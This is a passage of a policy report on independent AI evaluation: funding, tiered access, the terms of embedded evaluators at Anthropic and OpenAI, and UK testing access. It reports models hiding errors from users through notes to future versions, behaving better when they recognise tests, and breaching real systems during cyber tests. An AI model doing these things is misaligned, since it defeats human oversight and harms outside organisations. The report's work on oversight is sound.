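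METR is the best evidence that pooled donations can help an organization stay independent. In 2024, a group of philanthropists called The Audacious Project committed about $38 million to METR's joint work with RAND. METR has since raised more from donors. It took no payment from OpenAI when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and it reported how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. But donors can lose interest, and a charity that has used a few large gifts to hire 50 people may have to lay them off quickly.

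A formula would make funding steadier. SEMATECH, the chip makers' consortium, charged each member about 1% of its sales, within fixed limits. AI companies could pay a much smaller share and still transform public testing. One-thousandth of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 would have been $12 million, more than the US centre gets in a year. The companies should have no say in how a testing body spends the money, and they should be committed to several years of payments so that they can't withdraw funding after a bad report.

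### Giving partners different rights and duties

Tiered membership lets a joint body ask more of members with more resources. The largest institutes might each lead one test a year and contribute ten staff, while the smallest contribute one reviewer and help choose the questions. Without tiers, a body either asks too much of its small members or limits everyone's duties to what the smallest can manage.

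The nearest working example is Anthropic's scheme for outside evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the three levels of access that the company set up in autumn 2026. At the lowest level, non-profits such as SecureBio do narrow reviews and need permission to publish them. The middle group gets more information and can publish without approval. Only METR has access close to that of an employee.

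It is too early to judge whether this scheme works, and a company ranking its own evaluators is different from governments agreeing on ranks among themselves. The scheme does show that tiers give power to whoever decides on promotion, because evaluators who want to rise will try to please them. In a joint body, publishing the criteria for promotion would reduce that risk. Lower-tier members should also get the full test records for any model their governments plan to use, or they would again have to accept results they can't check.

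### Whether a small expert body can be enough

The gap may not need closing, although all these remedies assume that it does. A small group of experts may be able to test models effectively without matching a laboratory's budget, provided that it has access and can choose its own questions. Testers have to find only one of the serious faults that a company must prevent. The US centre's small staff found the vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and completed more than 40 evaluations.

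The UK institute's published results strongly support this view. Its staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The New York Times. Drawing on two years of tests, DSIT reports that models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, when a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. A single pre-launch test couldn't have revealed this trend.

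The AI Security Institute has also chosen questions that a company might not have asked. It published a large study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people, and it measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It found that the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since shrunk to 4 to 7 months. This matters to governments because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

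An institute of this size can get political leaders to listen. In November 2026 it warned in a letter to Andy Burnham that AI might improve faster than people's ability to control it, though it said it was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee and called for an international agreement. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, so the institute may not have been the only influence on him.

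These successes mostly involve finding faults, measuring trends and giving warnings. The number of staff matters much more for checking every important model before launch. According to the letter, there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A hundred experts can establish that such evidence is missing, but producing it for each new model may take far more people than any public institute has.

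A small body can use its staff better by deciding in advance which models deserve a full test. In the staffing example, the two evaluators left over when both teams are busy could spend a week checking each new model, and the full teams could then start with the most worrying ones. A quick check will sometimes miss a danger, so the body should list publicly which models it checked only briefly and which it never received. Anyone deciding whether to use a model could then see whether the body had found nothing wrong with it or had not had time to look.

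## Setting the terms for evaluators who work inside a company

Evaluators can learn more about a model if they work inside the company building it, where they can follow it through training and see how employees use it before launch. But the company owns the computers and the information, so the contract largely determines what the evaluators can find out and publish.

### What tests of a finished model miss

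Companies used to call in outside testers just before launch. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argued in September 2026 that this misses risks that arise during training and internal use. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users. A tester who received only the finished model might never have seen those instructions.

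Internal use can be dangerous too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. A check before launch wouldn't have covered those tests. Many researchers, including Apollo's, think outside observers based permanently at OpenAI could have prevented the attack, but this is hard to know because an observer would have had to be watching the right test and able to stop it.

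Tests of finished models are also becoming less reliable because models can often tell when someone is testing them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that signs of this awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. He also found that models did more covert harm when researchers removed the awareness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of their runs. In 200 runs, they have about a 37% chance of seeing none. Records of internal use help because they cover real work, which the model is less likely to classify as a test. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

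John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, says that evaluators also need access to training data to establish whether a company trained a model to do well on a particular test, such as one for resistance to shutdown.

Evaluators can do some of this work from outside the company. AISI suggests testing whenever risk may have risen, for example when a model in training beats the previous best, when a company connects a model to new tools, or when outside researchers find a new way to use it. A government institute could run tests in the last two cases from its own offices, but someone has to tell it when a model in training beats the previous best.

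Outsiders will usually know less about a training run than the people who carried it out. Apollo Research accepts this but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building a model, and that one group of specialists could serve several companies. A company could also show them secret material and let them publish only their conclusion. But the specialists can serve several companies only if outside assessment becomes normal across the industry.

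### The Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements

Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave.

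The table compares the main terms. For OpenAI it concentrates on Apollo and Transluce, which have published their conditions in the most detail.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | METR: risks, incidents and company practices. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report | Apollo: whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce: OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Team | METR: six people | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: a team for six weeks |
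| Access | METR: roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and documents |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Apollo: what OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. Transluce: anything for which OpenAI refuses a request |
| Staff | Employees can talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Apollo: only employees OpenAI has approved |
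| Payment | Accenture has a paid role | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers computing |
| Publication | METR: no company veto. SecureBio: needs approval | Evaluators reach their own conclusions, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | METR: narrow categories fixed in advance | Apollo: confidential information. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information |
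| Disputes | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |

### Scope and access

A contract's scope determines which questions the evaluators can investigate. Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training didn't encourage them to subvert human control.
- Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
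- They haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Claims this specific are useful because a reader can see which assurance failed. METR's first assessment at OpenAI also covers something specific, the company's largest run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model receives rewards for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

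An evaluator with a narrow scope can't easily follow an unexpected lead. Suppose Apollo's researchers heard that a model outside the agreed list had been deleting records of its activity. They would need OpenAI's permission to investigate, while METR's team at Anthropic could probably start without asking.

*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Researchers at Nightingale, another AI safety group, also doubted that Apollo could reach a definitive finding.

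According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit can request more access as it goes, and OpenAI decides on each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Any evaluator could easily copy this term. A company could still refuse access, but an unreasonable refusal would be embarrassing.

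Evaluators also need time to use the access they get. Before these arrangements, outside testers had anywhere from no time before a release to more than 20 working days. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Each of the three would have had to read almost 4,000 a day to finish them in six days.

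The researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The public may therefore learn less from a contract that gives evaluators access to every file but only a week to read them than from one that gives them four months to study a single training run.

Some exclusions are easy to defend. Evaluators rarely need to know what an individual customer typed, and companies have good reasons to protect their lawyers' advice. Excluding a model's architecture, or design, is harder to defend. Anthropic considers it commercially sensitive, but evaluators might need it to judge whether a model can do much of its reasoning without writing it down. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that disputes often arise because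 the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk.

Evaluators, like companies, have information they need to keep private. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that a company could spoil a private test if it saw the questions. This is a particular problem for embedded evaluators, who may have to run their tests on the company's machines. Transluce can use some of its own tests at OpenAI, so it needs to know whether OpenAI keeps a record of them and who can read that record.

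Technical methods can keep at least some tests confidential. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers who say that Google can't see an evaluator's prompts in a similar arrangement. These methods can hide a fixed list of questions, but they are less useful to an evaluator who wants to read documents and follow up on their contents.

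### Independence and payment

Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Its definition of independence excludes evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That is a sensible test, but METR's team depends on Anthropic operationally in at least one sense, because it uses the company's computers and offices.

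The companies also choose their evaluators. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Some vetting is necessary when evaluators will see unreleased models, but a company could also use it to keep out a persistent critic without outsiders knowing. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing how many people the company rejected and the general reason for each. OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which normally keep people from moving straight between a company and its overseer.

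Payment raises the same concern about divided loyalties. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a laboratory and expects to work there for three more years. If a harsh report raises the evaluator's chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, publishing it costs the evaluator $6 million on average, even if the laboratory never makes a threat.

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for their OpenAI pilot, and METR took none for the Hugging Face review. OpenAI provides Transluce with computing power, devices and temporary desks, support that is hard to avoid when the models can't leave the building. Evaluators have also publicly raised the issue of their independence in an open letter and in policies such as Transluce's on independence and transparency.

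Accenture, a consulting firm, is paid to evaluate Anthropic's models and also does other business with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the firm's tasks as testing models and their safeguards, attacking them to find weaknesses, and assessing whether they behave as intended. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity.

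Accenture is too large to depend on one evaluation contract, but a damaging report on Claude could hurt its other work with Anthropic and upset the businesses and governments it has helped adopt AI. Suppose the evaluation earns it $10 million a year and the other work $100 million. Doubling or removing the evaluation fee would hardly change its incentive to stay on good terms with Anthropic, so a rule that covered only the fee would leave most of the conflict of interest in place.

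Unlike the non-profits, Accenture also has experience of how large organisations use AI, so it may notice problems that a specialist in scheming would overlook. It could advise Anthropic privately on such problems while evaluators that have no other business with Anthropic write the reports that the public relies on. If Accenture does publish assessments, it should disclose the fee and the value of its other work with Anthropic alongside them.

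Goodfire's role at OpenAI already looks more like advice. It will use its tools to study what happens inside models and to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as a fourth outside judgement of the company.

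Refusing payment leaves an evaluator dependent on donors, and Anthropic itself says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

### Publication and redaction

Days before Anthropic's October announcement, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Both companies eventually got less control than they had wanted, which is some encouragement for evaluators negotiating a contract, especially when a company has publicly promised to let them in.

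Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that some details could help people with bad intentions or are commercially sensitive, so the company shows them to evaluators, who can publish reasoned conclusions.

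METR had some practice at this from reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the full text and judged the company's redactions by four criteria (METR, 2026). Readers still couldn't see the missing passages, but they had METR's opinion on them.

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Control over publication is easier to justify here than in most fields, because a careless sentence about a biological weapon could help someone build one. But Anthropic could remove a dangerous sentence without a general veto, and it says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

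Apollo Research will publish two reports on OpenAI, one on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the deal.

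Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this phrase covers much more than Anthropic's narrow categories. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

A stricter limit applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will study at least one, but it can't publish results about any of them. If it finds that an internal model deceives the engineers who work with it, the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce must leave the result out of its public report, however serious it is. This restriction largely defeats one purpose of embedding, since outside testers could already study released models.

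OpenAI also wants time to repair faults before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among seven principles that the company published on 22 September. Security researchers often give companies this time because an attacker could use an early report. But the contract needs a deadline, such as 30 days, because a company that has "reasonable time" can keep postponing the report until the model is obsolete.

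### Settling disputes

Transluce must first take a disagreement about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly if the earlier steps aren't enough. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, so no outside party decides the dispute.

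METR's right to criticise Anthropic's redactions works differently, because the company may drop a redaction to avoid a public complaint. That threat is weaker if METR worries that one complaint could end its access to future models. As with tests between laboratories, the contract should list the grounds for ending access, and unwelcome findings should not be among them.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful partly because it reveals differences between the two. A bank examiner works for a public authority with legal powers, and the bank can't choose the examiner, limit the examination to one department or end it after a disagreement.

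The parties could partly achieve this by agreeing on an outside arbitrator before work starts. The arbitrator could read the disputed passage under a confidentiality agreement and decide within, say, ten working days whether it fits the agreed categories. A government testing body might do this well, since its staff are used to handling sensitive material. The companies would lose the final say over a few paragraphs but could still protect real secrets.

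### Whether OpenAI's terms meet Altman's pledge

In September Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, but the November terms don't provide it. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo can talk only to approved staff. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR proposed in October. METR had said that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

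In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Nightingale founder Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four groups seem to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Messages between colleagues might reveal a team's doubts about a test it later described as a success, while a selected set of documents might leave them out.

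OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, the company's frontier assurances lead, says it is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of what this access covers, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access includes records of the rewards models received in training and, where available, records of their reasoning.

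That is much more than OpenAI's testers used to get, and no law required the company to offer it. OpenAI also says the assessments support its promises under the White House Accord, which requires an outside evaluator but not employee-like access. Mowshowitz finds it telling that OpenAI cites the Accord but not Altman's stronger pledge. He welcomes the pilot but thinks it clearly falls short of that pledge, and he seems right based on the published terms.

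A later phase could still close the gap. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they haven't settled the details. If the terms of that assessment are similar to the pilot's, it will be hard to keep explaining the limits by saying the work is only a pilot.

Some of the harshest criticism comes from critics with a stake in the matter. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the magazine discloses, and Nightingale works in the same field as the evaluators. But the main evidence comes from the evaluators' own statements, and OpenAI hasn't disputed the terms they describe.

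Anthropic comes closer to its promise, though only for METR. Its other evaluators have narrower access, and even METR can't see the model architecture.

### Employees who speak to evaluators

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for and which tests their colleagues don't trust. METR proposed in October that companies allow private interviews with staff. Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo, however, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, so the company learns who came forward.

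Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation. The requirement protects the company against rumours and employees who have misunderstood a project. But it lets OpenAI keep an accurate but embarrassing account out of the report if no document backs it up. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions, so the public would at least know that a question remained open.

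In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, and two of them dispute the company's stated reason. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. All three later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly walk back.

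This sequence of events doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for helping evaluators, since a company can have a valid reason to dismiss an employee who is also a critic. But other employees have to decide whether to speak without knowing whether the dismissals were justified. If they think they might lose their jobs for talking to Apollo, they will probably say less, even if OpenAI had a good reason for each dismissal.

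A clear rule would protect both employees and the company. The company could state in writing which subjects employees may discuss with evaluators and promise not to discipline anyone for an honest conversation within those limits. It could let employees talk to evaluators without telling their managers. If it later wanted to dismiss someone who had spoken to an evaluator, a person outside the management chain could first check whether the dismissal was connected to that conversation. OpenAI could still act against an employee who had leaked customer data or given a model to a rival.

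OpenAI's legal troubles may make its lawyers reluctant to go that far. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Anything an employee tells an evaluator could interest the state's lawyers. But this legal risk also makes a fixed written rule more valuable, because without one, managers would have to decide under pressure who may speak to evaluators.

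### When joint testing causes harm

Evaluators trying to make models safer can still cause harm outside the laboratory. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The incidents went back to April. The tests were meant to stay in simulated environments, but the models could reach real systems. Irregular, a security firm that has also tested OpenAI's models, was involved as a contractor.

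In August Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, as it explained in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Stopping was sensible while nobody could be sure the test environments were sealed, but it also meant outsiders could learn less about one of the most dangerous abilities of Anthropic's models. A badly prepared test can therefore harm the organisations it reaches and also interrupt tests that would have found other dangers.

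The contractor and the company each control part of the risk. The contractor may build the simulated network and know how it connects to the internet. The company knows what the model can do, decides whether to switch off its safeguards and can cut off access to it. Each may assume that the other has checked the boundary between the test and the internet.

The evaluators' contract should put one named person in charge of the whole test environment, with the power to stop the test. Before the test starts, that person would sign a statement that the model can't reach real systems. Somebody from the other organisation should check this separately, because people tend to overlook mistakes in their own work. The contract should also say who watches the test while it runs, who warns an outside organisation if something goes wrong, and who pays for any damage.

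The company should keep final responsibility, whoever makes a mistake, because it supplies the model, profits from it and is usually the only party that can shut it down everywhere. A contractor could still owe the company money for a careless error. Anthropic accepts a similar principle for its embedded evaluators, saying that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

The setup error in Zero Energy affected only the results and hurt no one, because the servers the models reached belonged to the test. A team preparing a new environment could therefore try it first with a weak model and confirm that nothing gets out before connecting one that is good at hacking.

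Attackers can also reach a company through its evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If its staff had kept an unreleased model or a list of Anthropic's unfixed weaknesses on the same systems, a successful attack could have been much more serious.

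A good reason for embedded evaluators to work on the company's hardware, as both Anthropic and OpenAI arrange, is that it leaves fewer copies of sensitive material for a thief to find. But the company may then be able to see what its evaluators read and write, including an unfinished report about its failures. The two sides can reduce that problem by keeping the evidence on company machines and the evaluators' notes and drafts on separate ones, and by checking for secrets before any data moves between them.

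## Keeping testing going across borders

A contract can set what an evaluator may see and publish, but it binds only its signatories. If the evaluator works for a foreign government, the company's own government can stop the testing even when the company and the evaluator want to continue. Britain's institute faced this problem in September 2026, when news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their new models.

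### How Britain lost access and got it back

Until then, the institute had unusually good access. The New York Times reports that in spring 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

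On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without giving it to the institute first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as finding that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access.

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the gap that month in a letter to a parliamentary committee. According to Mint, he added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and could still test "a range of models" that represented large jumps in ability, which is a weaker claim than saying it could test every important model.

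Members of Parliament had little other information. In January the government had declined to say which companies' latest models the institute had received, saying it gives no "running commentary" on testing (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). The Commons Business and Trade Committee had been asking since July to meet the institute, and its chair complained that the date offered fell when members would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

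Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also ordered the US centre to stop publishing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report. The date of the request isn't public, so the request may or may not explain why the institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier.

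On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request that AI developers not share models. The reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Reuters asked Trump's spokespeople and two of the companies about it and got no immediate reply (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, The Business Times).

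The best confirmation came from Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who said in a speech the next day that the government had worked with Washington and the laboratories to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he also said the institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Nobody has published the terms. Britain could still get each model "before release" if American officials tested it first, so the White House may have given up testing first or only agreed to test faster. Narayan was cautious when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

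OpenAI has clearly resumed giving the institute access, since it supplied GPT-6.2 Astra for the Zero Energy test in November, days before releasing the model. The institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has also resumed access, because it isn't clear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

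Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days, which is long enough for a model to find many flaws in British software.

### Why the company's own government has the last word

The American government used three ways of controlling access in 2026:

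- **A binding order.** On 12 June the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended the models for every customer because it couldn't easily separate them, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.
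- **A delayed launch.** Later in June the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve early customers one at a time, Hashim reports.
- **A request.** The September request had no announced legal force, but Anthropic appears to have followed it.

A company that receives a request knows an order could follow. It may also want government contracts or need to repair its relations with the US government. The government had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models, and RUSI argues that a company in that position has little power to refuse.

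An agreement between governments didn't prevent the interruption either. AISI had announced an April 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes to share access to models. But the request came from a White House office, not from the Commerce Department's institute, which had signed the agreement. A partner abroad therefore needs to know which parts of the other government an agreement binds.

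A third party with a veto can shorten a partnership considerably. Suppose there is a 95% chance each quarter that the company and the foreign institute both want to continue, so that their partnership lasts 20 quarters, or five years, on average. If there is also an independent 90% chance each quarter that the company's government allows it, the chance of continuing falls to 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, and the expected length falls to about seven quarters. These figures are invented, and the real interruption was temporary, but the institute has to plan for a shorter partnership than its relations with the companies would suggest.

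After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law would help against a company that sells in Britain and doesn't want to be tested. It would help much less with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had not given the model to any organisation outside the United States. If the US government forbade testing that British law required, an American company would probably obey the US government and stay out of the British market.

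The European Union's experience supports this, though it isn't a direct test of the law. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The EU's AI Office, a separate body, has published legal powers to demand access, but RUSI reports that laboratories are reluctant to deal with it voluntarily because it is a regulator.

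### The American reasons and the British reply

A senior American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

There is a reasonable case for going first. A model that can find unknown flaws in software gives every early user a list of things to attack. If British testers found a flaw in an American power company's systems before the company could fix it, one more group would have to keep it secret. Each extra tester is also another target for thieves.

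This argument is weaker than it looks for a model that stays on the developer's computers. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies themselves couldn't stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a close ally out for a few weeks does little to reduce the main risk, which is theft from the companies. It may also hurt the United States. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity than the US centre.

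The British government avoided a public quarrel. It said that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it was working closely with the US, while Narayan lobbied privately for access. This approach seems to have worked, although the outcome doesn't show whether the US government was persuaded or had just finished securing its systems. Some British officials feared that only the US would end up reviewing frontier models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

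Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expects worse. He thinks Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that depends on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal is only weak evidence against the strongest version of that forecast, since he was talking about two years and only a few months have passed.

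Britain is also trying to depend less on foreign technology. In June the government put its investment in domestic AI at £1.6 billion, with £500 million for British companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warns that national control of AI is a complex problem. Even if Britain built a successful model, the institute couldn't use it to find out what an American one can do.

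### What the International Network can and can't do

Ten governments belong to the International Network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in May 2024 and held their first meeting in San Francisco that November. Three members had already run the first joint test by then.

The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its present name replaces "safety" with measurement, evaluation and science, which is closer to what the members do together. The new name also suits a group whose governments disagree about regulation. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI rules as a "globalist scheme" in the same week that the White House's request became public, but governments can compare measurements through the network without accepting such rules.

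In July 2026 the members met in Seoul alongside a large machine learning conference. Companies and civil society groups also took part. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the members compared evaluation tools, discussed the problems of testing agents, and completed their first guide to good practice. The institute publishes the guide, and TNW describes the network as led by the UK.

The members seem to have followed CSIS's advice to be selective about joint work. Their visible results after more than two years are modest, a few joint tests and a guide on a fairly narrow subject, but other testers can use them. The network has also left decisions about acceptable risk to others, as Adan and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) wanted, which probably made it easier for the United States to stay.

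Neither piece of advice dealt with a member losing access because of another member's government. Narayan said Britain had kept its access through direct talks with Washington and the companies, including a gathering of AI developers hosted by King Charles in Scotland. The network's shared measurements did not entitle Britain to access an American model.

A permanent secretariat, a small staff serving all the members equally, wouldn't have changed that, since it would have had no authority over the White House. It could still be useful, because the network now relies so heavily on one institute that a cut in Britain's budget or a quarrel between London and Washington could interrupt everybody's work. TNW suggests that Washington may see a British-led network of institutes that depend on American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A secretariat with staff from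 several members might ease that suspicion, but each member would have to give up money or people it could have used for testing.

Membership involves a similar trade-off. China and India have their own institutes, according to The New York Times, but neither belongs to the network. Admitting them would bring in more languages, more testers and, in China's case, developers of some of the strongest open-weight models. But the existing members would probably share less with one another about unreleased American models. The network could avoid some of this loss by inviting outsiders to comment on guides it will publish anyway, while keeping sensitive results within smaller groups.

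### What partners can safely exchange

Governments can share a test's method, its results, or access to the model. These differ greatly in how useful they are and how much harm a leak would do.

| What they share | What the recipient gains | What a leak could reveal | Whose consent they need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General methods, such as scoring rules and software | It can run its own tests and compare scores | Little, unless the questions themselves are dangerous | Usually only the institute that wrote them |
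| Private test questions | It can repeat a test exactly | Developers could train for the test, and attackers could learn from it | The institute that wrote them |
| Summary results | Early warning, without needing the model | A company's plans, or the existence of a new ability | Often the company |
| Detailed results | It can check the finding and repair its own systems | Working attacks and unfixed flaws | The company, and perhaps its government |
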